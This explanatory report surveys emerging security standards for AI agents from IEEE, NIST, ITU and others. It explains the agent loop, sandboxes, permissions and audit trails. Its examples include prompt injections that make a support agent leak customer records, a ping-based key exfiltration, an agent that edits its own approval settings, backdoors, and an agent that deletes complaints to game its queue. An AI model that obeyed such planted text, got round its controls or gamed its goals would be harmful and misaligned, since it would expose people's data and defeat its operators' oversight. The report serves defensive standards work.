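# Security standards for AI agents and the lack of an agreed definition of "secure"

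## How AI agents act, and what a security standard specifies

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by repeatedly calling software tools. The tools may search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or approve a payment, so mistakes by the agent or manipulation by outsiders affect real computer systems. Standards bodies, including the engineering association IEEE and the US standards agency NIST, have started work on what would make agents secure, but they started late. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries say that immature standards are one of the things that make agents riskier. They advise that, until standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and give them only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

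### The agent loop

The meaning of "agent" varies, but NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names two parts that most descriptions share: a generative AI model and the software around it that equips it with tools. NIST calls this software scaffolding, though many developers call it the harness. It runs the tools, stores the memory and determines what text the model receives.

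Take a customer-support agent at an online shop. It reads the email that arrives at the support address, queries the customer database and can send email. One round of its work goes like this:

1. The shop's staff state the task in ordinary language, for example "answer customers' questions about their orders". The harness passes this text to the model together with a description of each available tool.
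2. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to open the newest unanswered message.
3. The harness runs the operation, using the account that the shop has set up on its mail server.
4. The harness appends the result, here the customer's message, to all the earlier text and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model generates the next call, perhaps a database query for the order number in the message, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

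*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same loop with a user who asks for a summary of an event mentioned in recent emails. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes a file. Larger systems add long-term memory, or sub-agents that work on parts of the task, but the model still only produces text, which the harness turns into actions. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, treats the harness as a natural place to monitor, log and block actions.

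### Why prompt injection is possible

Suppose a stranger emails the support address. The message complains about a late parcel, then, in text too pale for a person to notice, tells the agent to look up another customer's record and send it to an outside address. At step 4 the harness adds the whole message to the model's input, and the model may well generate the tool calls to carry out those instructions. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document, and direct when the attacker types it into the system as a user.

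Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so the input can't run as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be fixed this way. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a probability for the next token from all the earlier ones. The shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email are all in that sequence, and nothing in the calculation separates instructions from data.

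Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to prioritize the shop's instructions over anything in the email. Both methods make attacks harder. David C regards them as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one, and wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly class trained-in priorities as best-effort heuristics, because researchers have repeatedly broken them.

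Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some risk. An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. It has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and a customer's email asking for a copy of an invoice is both data and a request. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a model can ignore every planted instruction and still go wrong, because the data shapes the inputs of its tool calls. They give the example of a tool description with poisoned usage examples. For the shop, an email that states a false delivery address, without giving any instruction, would be enough to cause this.

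The support agent is hard to secure even when it is well designed, because it combines the three capabilities that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum suggests removing at least one of them where the risk is high. An email agent, for instance, could process only messages from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. A support agent has to answer strangers' questions about their private orders, so it can limit each capability but can hardly give one up.

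### Sandbox, permissions and audit trail

If the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, the agent also needs limits set outside the model. Most proposals combine three controls.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. The restrictions hold whatever text the model generates, so if the network blocks a connection, the agent cannot open it even when a malicious email persuades it to try. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a prompt injection with little effect inside a tight sandbox could lead to data theft where the agent has broad file access and stored passwords. But a sandbox does not check what passes through the connections it allows. The support agent needs access to the database and outgoing mail, which is enough for an attacker to steal data.

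Permissions are the rules that say which actions an agent may take, on what, and for whom. They can let the support agent read orders but not issue refunds, a distinction too fine for most sandboxes. Their weakness is the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, as its permissions allow. David C passes on a simple remedy from an online discussion, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. The shop's support agent could then open only the sender's record, provided the shop can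 establish who the sender is.

An audit trail is a record that investigators can use to reconstruct an agent's actions and attribute them to someone. It is the only one of these controls that helps after the others have failed. It can sometimes help earlier, since attackers usually need several attempts and failed tool calls may reveal the attack. But an audit trail doesn't stop attacks by itself, and it can mislead. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The attack is detected late because the logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things. The problem is worse if an agent can write to its own logs, and the agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they can't.

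### The older vocabulary of computer security

Computer security had a working definition long before agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. US law still defines a cybersecurity incident largely in terms of these goals, in wording that appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). At the shop, a leaked customer record breaches confidentiality, a falsified order breaches integrity, and a flood of messages that keeps the agent from answering anyone breaches availability.

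Engineers make such goals more precise with a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The shop's threat model might assume that anyone can email the agent as often as they like, but that no outsider can alter the harness. If a supplier of one of the tools might also be dishonest, the shop has a different threat model and will need different defences.

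A security policy is a precise rule about what is allowed, which the system must enforce. Under one such policy, an agent may read only the record of the customer it is answering, and may send mail only to the address in that record. This counts as a policy because a program can check each action against it, which it couldn't do with an instruction as vague as "be careful with customer data".

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents typically have the same access to all their tools whatever the task, and they describe a resulting vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make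 the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` performs.

Under complete mediation, the system checks every access against the policy and does not rely on an earlier approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system without this protection, in which a support agent much like the shop's sorts customer tickets and retrieves account details. Its owner grants it broad access at start-up, and the system then reuses the stored approvals. When an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, those approvals give access to account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.

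The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. Designers try to keep this set small and out of the attacker's reach. Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp left part of it within reach because the agent could edit its own settings file, where an injected instruction could add commands to the list that ran without approval. Whether an agent's model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on what enforces the policy. If the shop relies only on a sentence in the model's instructions to keep one customer from seeing another's record, the model is part of the base. If the harness rejects every query outside the policy, the model can fail without breaking that rule.

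### What counts as a standard

People use "standard" loosely for several kinds of document, and the differences matter when someone claims that an agent complies with one.

A formal standard is a text, adopted by a recognised body under its own procedures, that sets requirements a product can meet or fail. It is usually optional until a law or contract refers to it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and David C links his advice on prompt injection to them.

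A voluntary guideline recommends practices and leaves readers to decide how to apply them. The ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are an example. They advise operators to limit an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible". This is sensible advice for an engineer, but an inspector can do little with it, because an operator without a strict allowlist can say that one was not possible.

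An open protocol is a published message format that lets products from different makers work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data. It includes controls over which tools an agent may use, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that their security depends on how carefully developers implement them. A shop could use MCP correctly and still expose its entire customer database.

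A conformance test determines whether a product meets a stated requirement. A benchmark measures performance, such as the share of attacks an agent resists, but a score of 95% is a pass or a fail only when there is a requirement to compare it against. The Frontier Model Forum observes that many agent security problems lack standardised benchmarks, and in January 2026 NIST asked the public how to assess the security of a particular agent system.

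A standardised architecture would draw on all of this to name the components of an agent system, define the interfaces between them, state the properties each must have, and supply tests. The following example shows how this might look for the support agent.

| Element | Illustration for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Named components | Model, harness, policy checker, mail and database tools, log store |
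| Interfaces | The message in which the harness asks the policy checker about a tool call; the format of a log entry |
| Required properties | Every tool call reaches the policy checker; the agent cannot alter the policy or the log |
| Tests | Testers send emails with planted instructions and check that no record leaves for an address outside the policy |

The interfaces are the difficult part to specify. A policy checker can evaluate a request such as "Send this message to this address." An agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes makes no such clear requests, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies at that level. They also note that an assessment holds only for the components assessed. If the model is part of the trusted computing base, each new version of the model requires a new assessment.

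### Questions inside the word "secure"

People can agree on every definition above and still disagree about whether the support agent is secure, because "secure" does not specify for whom. Saltzer and Schroeder called an act unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. Here the shop controls the database, even though the records in it describe customers. If the shop orders the agent to forward purchase histories to a marketing contractor, the agent is secure from the shop's point of view, but the customer may disagree.

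A security standard also has to specify which threats it covers. NIST lists adversarial attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the support agent deleted difficult complaints because that shortened its queue, this would not count as a security failure under a threat model that contains only outside attackers.

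People also disagree about where enforcement belongs. The shop can rely on training and instructions to keep the model from mailing records to strangers, or it can have the mail server reject any recipient not on file. The server's check is far more predictable, but it also blocks replies to honest customers who write from a new address.

A standard also has to specify how much assurance is enough. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because the designer must show that they foresaw every possible threat. Probabilistic defences make this harder. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a check that works 99% of the time leaves 1% to exploit, and email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent a hundred messages would have about a 63% chance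 of getting through at least once, and one who learned from the failures would probably do better. The standard's writers have to decide whether to accept a measured failure rate of this kind, demand a proof, or accept evidence that the shop followed good practice.

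## What IEEE, NIST and other bodies have started or published

Standards bodies began most of their work on agents after mid-2025, and little of it sets requirements yet. IEEE authorised at least fifteen projects on agents between September 2025 and September 2026. In 2026 NIST published a request for information, launched a standards programme and released a draft taxonomy of attacks. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is setting up a group on AI security.

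### How IEEE starts a standard

IEEE starts work on a standard by approving a Project Authorization Request (PAR), which states the title and scope of the proposed document. A working group then drafts the text, a balloting group votes on it, and IEEE's standards board approves the result. Until the board approves it, the standard's number starts with a P, so P3709 is still a proposed standard, and no product can comply with it yet.

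The plan may take years to carry out. The new projects IEEE (2025) approved on 10 December 2025, including one on benchmarking agents, have until December 2029. The board also extended about 60 older projects that day, including a standard for software safety.

While a working group is drafting a standard, the scope is the best public guide to its contents. A scope is usually a paragraph long, and the group can add definitions and requirements that the scope doesn't mention. If a scope doesn't mention sandboxing, that is therefore weak evidence that the finished standard will omit it, and an explicit exclusion is much stronger evidence.

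### IEEE's architecture projects

Judging by its title, IEEE's P3709, *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is the project most likely to produce a general architecture for agents. The board approved it on 10 September 2025. Its two-sentence scope describes a technical framework that addresses commercial use and defines specific technical requirements, but doesn't mention security or name any component. Under that scope, the working group could write something like the architecture sketched above for the support agent, with a policy checker and a log store, or a general description of how businesses use agents.

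P3794, *Standard for Technical Requirements of Knowledge Management Agents*, approved on 4 November 2025, is more specific about structure but covers a narrower class of agent. It will define a reference architecture with modules for memory, planning, tool orchestration and action, and set requirements for each. The tool orchestration module appears to do part of what the harness does in the agent loop. The scope names no security component, although it mentions "other modules", so the group could add a policy checker. A company could build all four named modules and still have nothing to stop a planted instruction from reaching its customer database. In mid-2026 IEEE (2026) added a related guide, P3794.1, on building collections of agent skills.

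The most developed of the architecture projects is for factories. The board approved P3945, IEEE's *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, on 12 February 2026. It will define agent roles, interactions and data flows for "scalable, secure, and reliable multi-agent operation", and connect agents to equipment that follows IEC 62264, the international standard for linking business software to factory control systems. Two companion projects deal with the interfaces:

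- P3945.1 covers messages between agents from different vendors. Its scope includes levels of interoperability and conformance testing.
- P3945.2 covers the interface between an agent and its tools, data and control systems, with the aim of making that interaction secure and auditable.

P3945.2 comes closest of these projects to covering how a harness could check a tool call against a policy. Its scope states goals but names no mechanisms, and it says the interface model should stay "implementation-neutral". Two factories could perhaps follow it and still have quite different permission rules and log formats. None of the three scopes mentions sandboxing. They apply only to industrial systems, so they would not cover the shop's support agent. In May, IEEE (2026) approved another part, P3945.3, on classifying industrial agents and assessing their maturity.

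### Identity and agent descriptions

Two other projects address what information one agent can get about another. This matters when agents from different companies work together, such as when the shop's support agent asks a parcel company's agent where an order is.

IEEE's P3763, *Standard for a Framework for Trusted Digital Identity-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks*, approved on 10 September 2025, will specify how to create identities for agents and manage their attributes and credentials. The scope also includes a "Know Your Agent" service, a name that recalls banks' "know your customer" checks. The stated aim is a "secure and controllable environment", which the scope ties to the parties being who they say they are and their authorised actions being legitimate.

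That is useful but covers only part of security. With such a framework, the shop's agent could reject an impostor claiming to be the parcel company. The framework wouldn't protect it from a planted instruction passed on by the parcel company's real agent, because the sender's identity would be genuine. The scope also doesn't mention isolating agents or recording what they do.

P3931 concerns what the other agent can do. The board approved it on 26 March 2026, and it has the most detailed scope of the six projects. IEEE's *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability* will define a machine-readable description of an agent, a registry that stores such descriptions, and protocols for searching the registry. The process would work roughly as follows:

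1. A developer describes the agent's capabilities, inputs and outputs, versions, runtime environment and resource limits in a common format.
2. The developer registers the description. Digital signatures and timestamps allow others to check later changes, including a revocation.
3. Another agent queries the registry, ranks the matches by capability, performance and compatibility, and negotiates a connection.

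An agent's declared description may not match what it does, according to the project's purpose statement, which Galpin (2026) reprints in *IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter, issue #2*. A person might notice the mismatch from context, but an agent that relies only on the machine-readable entry may not. A malicious or badly configured agent could then attract work that it can't or shouldn't do.

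To address this, the scope includes validation mechanisms, test suites, compliance assertions and "plugfests", events at which vendors connect their products to see whether they work together. It excludes identity frameworks, trust scoring systems, collaborative governance policies and industry-specific business rules.

These exclusions limit what the shop can learn from the registry. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since it was signed, but another system must establish who the signer is and whether to trust them. P3763 might supply the identity, although neither scope refers to the other project. The registry's scope also allows an entry to state that the parcel agent runs in a restricted environment, but it does not require the restriction or make the operator enforce it.

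### Benchmarks and evidence

On 10 December 2025, IEEE approved P3777, a project to develop a *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*. The standard will define metrics, evaluation protocols and reporting rules so that different laboratories can reproduce and compare each other's results. The possible dimensions to measure are efficiency, robustness, adaptability, ethical compliance and interoperability. Security is not listed, though a working group could reasonably test resistance to prompt injection under robustness.

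P3777 favours "objective, binary evaluation measures wherever possible", and a conformance test needs a binary result. But the security requirement to test against would have to come from somewhere else.

P7022, an IEEE project outside the best-known six, comes closer to providing a basis for audits. The project was approved on 26 March 2026 and covers a *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. The standard would apply to the support agent because its scope includes customer service and customer relationship software. Its planned contents include a classification of failures such as inappropriate tool use, requirements for tracing an action back to the prompt that led to it, and trace logs as evidence of conformance. They also include human verification, and escalation to a person when the system's confidence is low.

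P7022 is mainly about reliability, however, and its scope doesn't mention attackers. A log that is good enough to explain an honest mistake may not be enough if an attacker can alter it. The scope also excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning and mechanisms that correct an agent's behaviour. The standard could therefore require the shop to record and escalate a harmful sequence of tool calls without specifying how to control the planning that produced it.

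### How IEEE's projects use the word "secure"

IEEE's other agent projects are mostly for single industries. They include customer-service agents for power grids (P3850), agents for materials research (P3933, which IEEE (2026) approved in February) and interoperability between scientific agents, including laboratory equipment (P3971, on IEEE's list for March 2026). Another project is a recommended practice for agentic food waste management in schools. None of the titles on the board's 2026 lists mentions sandboxing, permissions or audit trails for agents.

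Two older IEEE projects address the security or safety of AI models. P7018, approved in June 2023, will set out a framework for reducing security risks and privacy leaks in generative pretrained models. P3395, *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, was approved in September 2023 and will describe a strategy for the behaviour of AI models, dealing with risks such as malicious use and "rogue AI's". Neither scope mentions the harness, which turns a model's tool calls into actions.

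IEEE has also finished some general security standards that could apply to agents. One, 3409-2026, covers zero trust, an approach close to complete mediation in which a system verifies each request, even from programs inside the company's network. Another, 3389-2026, is a technical framework for runtime application self-protection, in which software detects and blocks attacks on itself while it runs. Neither title mentions AI, and neither approach can enforce limits on an agent until a policy defines what the agent may do.

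The scopes of P3763, P3945 and P3945.2 all describe their aim as something secure, but none defines the term or describes the lack of a common definition as a problem. The projects also differ in emphasis. P3763 connects security with identity and authorisation, P3945 pairs it with reliability, and P3931 is concerned with false descriptions. The purpose of P3931 comes closest to discussing the issue, stating that interaction between agents raises challenges that "differ fundamentally from traditional human–computer or system security models". The drafts may define the term later, but at present nobody could combine these scopes into one test of whether an agent is secure.

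### NIST's request for information and Initiative

NIST has approached agent security more directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI standards and evaluation, published its request for information on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It focused on risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, rather than weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flawed authentication.

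For the support agent, the three categories of risk mentioned earlier would look like this:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | An attacker corrupts the training data, or plants text that the model reads while working | An email makes the agent send out another customer's record |
| Intentional backdoors | Someone has built hidden behaviour into the model | A certain phrase in an email makes the model ignore its instructions |
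| Uncompromised models | The model threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability although nobody has tampered with it | The agent deletes difficult complaints to shorten its queue |

The third category makes NIST's idea of security unusually broad because it includes models that pursue misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Many engineers would call the deleted complaints a reliability or safety failure rather than a security failure.

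In its request for information, NIST asks which security controls exist at the level of the model, the surrounding system and human oversight, and how mature they are. Other questions cover sandboxing (constraining the environment in which an agent acts), network permissions, monitoring, and whether operators can undo an agent's unwanted actions. NIST also asks how existing cybersecurity practice may be unsuitable for agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later summarized the answers in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

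CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the comment period had ended. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives a largely economic reason: without confidence that agents are reliable and can work with each other, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars. Under the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry-led bodies can use when they write standards. It also works to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. The second pillar supports open protocols for agents. NIST identifies barriers to interoperability, while the US National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects. The third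 pillar is research on how agents prove their identity and on security evaluations. NIST has also issued a concept paper on agent identity, and the evaluations could inform protocol developers and help consumers compare products.

Under this plan NIST supplies guidelines, research and measurements, and leaves the standards themselves largely to industry.

NIST also has a more conventional project, based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for several uses of AI, with separate ones for single agents and for systems of several agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. Because the catalogue already includes controls for access and audit, the overlays could turn questions about agents into requirements that security auditors know how to check, at least where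 the existing controls fit.

The Initiative may also produce an interoperability profile, a document explaining how to use existing protocols together. Meta Intelligence, a technology website, reports that NIST plans a first version for the last quarter of 2026, based on MCP and on A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. This report is weak evidence because NIST's launch announcement doesn't mention a profile, only research, guidelines and "further deliverables" in the months ahead. The website also lists testing and evaluation as one of the Initiative's three pillars, which doesn't match NIST's own list.

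### NIST's draft taxonomy

On 9 November 2026 NIST released the first public draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). Its authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice-technology company ElevenLabs. The draft classifies attacks on machine learning systems by the learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary. Comments close on 18 December.

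The draft continues an earlier NIST series on attacks against machine learning, but with a new emphasis. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) described its focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and pointed to a new index of agentic attacks. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST has recently begun to use in its documents in place of AI. The term covers the same systems, so the draft is not limited to future, more capable technology.

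A shared taxonomy would help with threat models. If the shop and its supplier use the same name for an attack, a contract can state whether the agent must resist it, and two testing laboratories can tell whether they have tested the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues say they intend the draft to provide this common language for other standards and future practice guides.

The draft does not supply those standards, because a list of attacks and mitigations doesn't determine which attacks a support agent must withstand or how often it may fail. Its classification is built around an attacker, so it fits some of NIST's own categories better than others. It suits planted emails and backdoors, but has no obvious place for an uncompromised agent that deletes complaints on its own.

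### ITU, ISO/IEC and other bodies

The most direct statement that a common approach is missing comes from ITU. In its *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, published ahead of a workshop in March 2026, Arnaud Taddei, chair of ITU's security standards group (Study Group 17), predicts a wave of products based on agents and adds, "We have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner." Individual vendors have their own defences, which the article calls bespoke solutions, but Taddei sees no model that works across them. This is a narrower claim than saying that nobody can define a secure agent.

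Taddei compares the work ahead with the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of four decades ago. OSI divided network communication into layers and defined what each layer does for the one above, so that different companies could build different layers. An equivalent for agents would have to define what the model, the harness, the identity system and the tools can each rely on the others to do. Taddei wants it to include a "trust control plane" that keeps humans involved.

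Study Group 17 was creating a working group for this purpose, called Question 16/17: AI Security, and merging two others that deal with digital identity for agents. By July the plans included common terminology, reference architectures for agent discovery, and ways to make credentials work across systems, according to *What ITU's New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation* (2026), an article for the building-controls trade. IEEE's P3931 is also about discovery, and P3763 includes credentials.

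A different idea came out of an ITU workshop in 2025. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records the concern that a human who must approve every action of an agent will either become a bottleneck or approve everything without looking. The proposed remedy is to move the review to an earlier point, before the agent acts, in three parts:

1. The operator supplies a separate model of the system in which the agent works, which auditors can inspect. "Model" here means a description of that system, such as the shop's database and mail server and what each operation does to them.
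2. The operator states in terms of that description what counts as safe or approved behaviour. The shop might state that no record may go to an address other than the one it contains.
3. The agent must provide evidence that each action complies with that statement.

This would let a standard avoid defining "safe" for every agent. The standard would prescribe the form of the definition and the evidence, and each operator would fill in the content. That is useful because a shop and a hospital need different rules. But an agent could comply fully with a bad definition, so someone would still have to judge whether the shop's rules protect its customers. The description also has to be right, because if it omits a way for data to leave the mail server, the evidence will not cover that route. ITU also recorded that Study Group 17 would take up communication between agents after the workshop.

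The joint AI standards of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, cover part of the problem under generative AI. An amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the basic vocabulary for AI, names prompt injection as a vulnerability of generative systems and refers readers to ISO/IEC 27090 for it, according to the standards distributor iTeh Standards. ETSI's baseline requirements, mentioned earlier, are also for AI models and systems in general. Such documents apply to an agent because it contains a model, but the permissions of a mail tool, for example, belong to the surrounding software.

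China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released draft guidelines on the security of agent interactions on 29 July, together with draft guidelines for AI browsers, according to USITO (2026), a trade association for American technology companies in China. The drafts contain practices for providers of agents, browsers and tools. The committee allowed two weeks for comments.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, is also developing an Open Delegation & Identity Standard for agents that act across company boundaries. It extends protocols that businesses already use for logging in and granting access. IEEE, NIST, ITU and CoSAI are all working on agent identity, but none has announced a standard devoted to sandboxing agents. One likely reason is that companies need a common format before they can recognise each other's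 agents, whereas any company can sandbox its own agents without coordinating with others.

### Status of the main documents

The table lists the controls named in each scope or announcement. A finished standard may include more. "In development" means that the project is authorised or under way but has no approved standard.

| Body | Document | Date | Status | Sandboxing, permissions or audit | Conformance test |
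|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | P3709, agentic AI framework | PAR September 2025 | In development | None named | None named |
| IEEE | P3763, trusted identity | PAR September 2025 | In development | Permissions in part: identity and credentials | None named |
| IEEE | P3794, knowledge-management agents | PAR November 2025 | In development | None named | None named |
| IEEE | P3777, benchmarking | PAR December 2025 | In development | None named | Benchmarks, binary where possible |
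| IEEE | P3945 and parts 1 and 2, industrial agents | PAR February 2026 | In development | Audit and secure tool access as goals, in part 2 | Planned in part 1, for interoperability |
| IEEE | P3931, descriptions and registries | PAR March 2026 | In development | None for the agent's own actions | Planned, for compatibility |
| IEEE | P7022, trustworthy enterprise AI | PAR March 2026 | In development | Audit: trace logs and traceability | Conformance evidence, no test suite named |
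| NIST | SP 800-53 overlays for AI | August 2025 | Proposal | To come from the existing catalogue | None in the proposal |
| NIST | Request for information | January 2026 | Comments closed in March | Asks about limits, permissions and monitoring; requires none | No |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme launched | Research on identity; no requirements | No |
| NIST | SP 2400-102, attack taxonomy | November 2026 | Draft, comments close 18 December | Describes mitigations; not a control specification | No |
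| ITU | Study Group 17 work on agents | 2026 | In development | Permissions in part: identity and credentials | None named |
| USITO, on TC260 | Agent interaction guidelines | July 2026 | Draft, comments closed in August | Security practices; controls not listed in the notice | None named |
| CoSAI | Open Delegation & Identity Standard | Undated | In development | Permissions: identity and delegation | None named |

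## The view that secure means risk managed with adapted cybersecurity practice

Many of the companies and agencies that advise on agents treat security as risk management. An agent is software that runs on ordinary computers and networks, which engineers have decades of experience protecting. Nobody can make a system perfectly safe, so on this view an agent is secure when its operator has identified the risks, reduced them with suitable controls and accepted what remains.

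### The case for extending existing practice

In its response to NIST's request for information, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, described agentic AI as an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which summarised the response, the Coalition thinks NIST already has a solid baseline of standards for software and AI, and should concentrate new work on what is unique to agents. One such feature is context. Agents can chain actions across several systems, so the risk depends heavily on the permissions and connections an operator gives them. For example, a model with a database password can do far more damage than one that can only draft replies.

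The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold much the same view. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. The agencies recommend proven methods such as identity management, continuous monitoring and incident response.

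One of the agencies' own scenarios supports this view. In the attack on the support-ticket system with stored approvals, the owner had not thoroughly reviewed the scheduling component's privileges, and the attacker moved on to neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds. A privilege review, a fresh check on each request or a barrier between the agents could have stopped or contained the attack, and engineers used all of these before language models existed. The scenario is hypothetical, so it can't show how often such controls work, but it illustrates how an attack on an agent can depend on ordinary mistakes.

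Ordinary controls don't cover everything, so the adapted practice adds others for the model and the harness. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the controls by layer. For the support agent, they might look like this:

- At the model layer, the developer trains the model to give the shop's instructions priority over anything in a customer's email.
- Around the model, the shop limits which files and networks the agent can reach. It also runs a classifier, a separate program that flags text resembling known attacks.
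- The harness logs each tool call and refuses to fetch web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent put stolen data into a made-up address and collect the data when the agent opens the link.
- At the tool layer, the shop connects tools from a vetted directory and tries any others in a sandbox first.

Several layers of defence help because one can catch what another misses. Suppose a classifier missed 10% of planted instructions and the model, without the classifier, followed 5% of them. If the two defences failed independently, 0.5% of attacks would succeed when both were used. They may not fail independently, because an attacker can search for wording that gets past both, and more attacks would then succeed.

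The controls also make agents less useful, so this view involves weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. The Forum suggests granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this interferes with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox. It also shares a concern raised at ITU's 2025 workshop that people may approve requests without reading them.

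Singapore has taken a similar approach. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote an addendum on agents to its existing guidelines for AI systems. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), CSA announced the final text on 17 June 2026, and the measures are voluntary. The examples in CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection, at different levels of autonomy. This fits the idea that the right controls depend on what the agent does.

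These bodies mostly recommend a process and say less about what "secure" means. The phrase "risk identified, reduced and accepted" describes what an operator would achieve by following their advice.

### What NIST's respondents agreed on

The responses to NIST's request give some idea of how widely people hold this view. NIST (2026) reported over 500 responses in slides from May, and Riggs and colleagues summarised them the same month in NIST AI 800-5. They found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that concerns about these threats are a barrier to adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

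*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an independent review of the filings for the Tech Policy Institute in Washington, reached similar conclusions. It counted over 80 substantive comments. This figure and NIST's can both be right if most responses were brief or said little about the questions. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Yet respondents treated agents as categorically different from older software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, persistent memory and rapid action.

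Those positions are compatible. A company can believe that agents are new in kind and still want NIST to add agent-specific controls to a catalogue that its auditors already know. Wallsten and Oh Lam's review also shows where respondents thought the existing material falls short:

- On identity, respondents saw NIST's digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity.
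- On monitoring, Splunk, the Partnership on AI and others called standards for logging underdeveloped.
- On incidents, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the US federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the support agent deletes complaints using its own permissions, for example, nobody has broken in.
- On prompt injection, Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that defences inside the model are insufficient, and wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside it.

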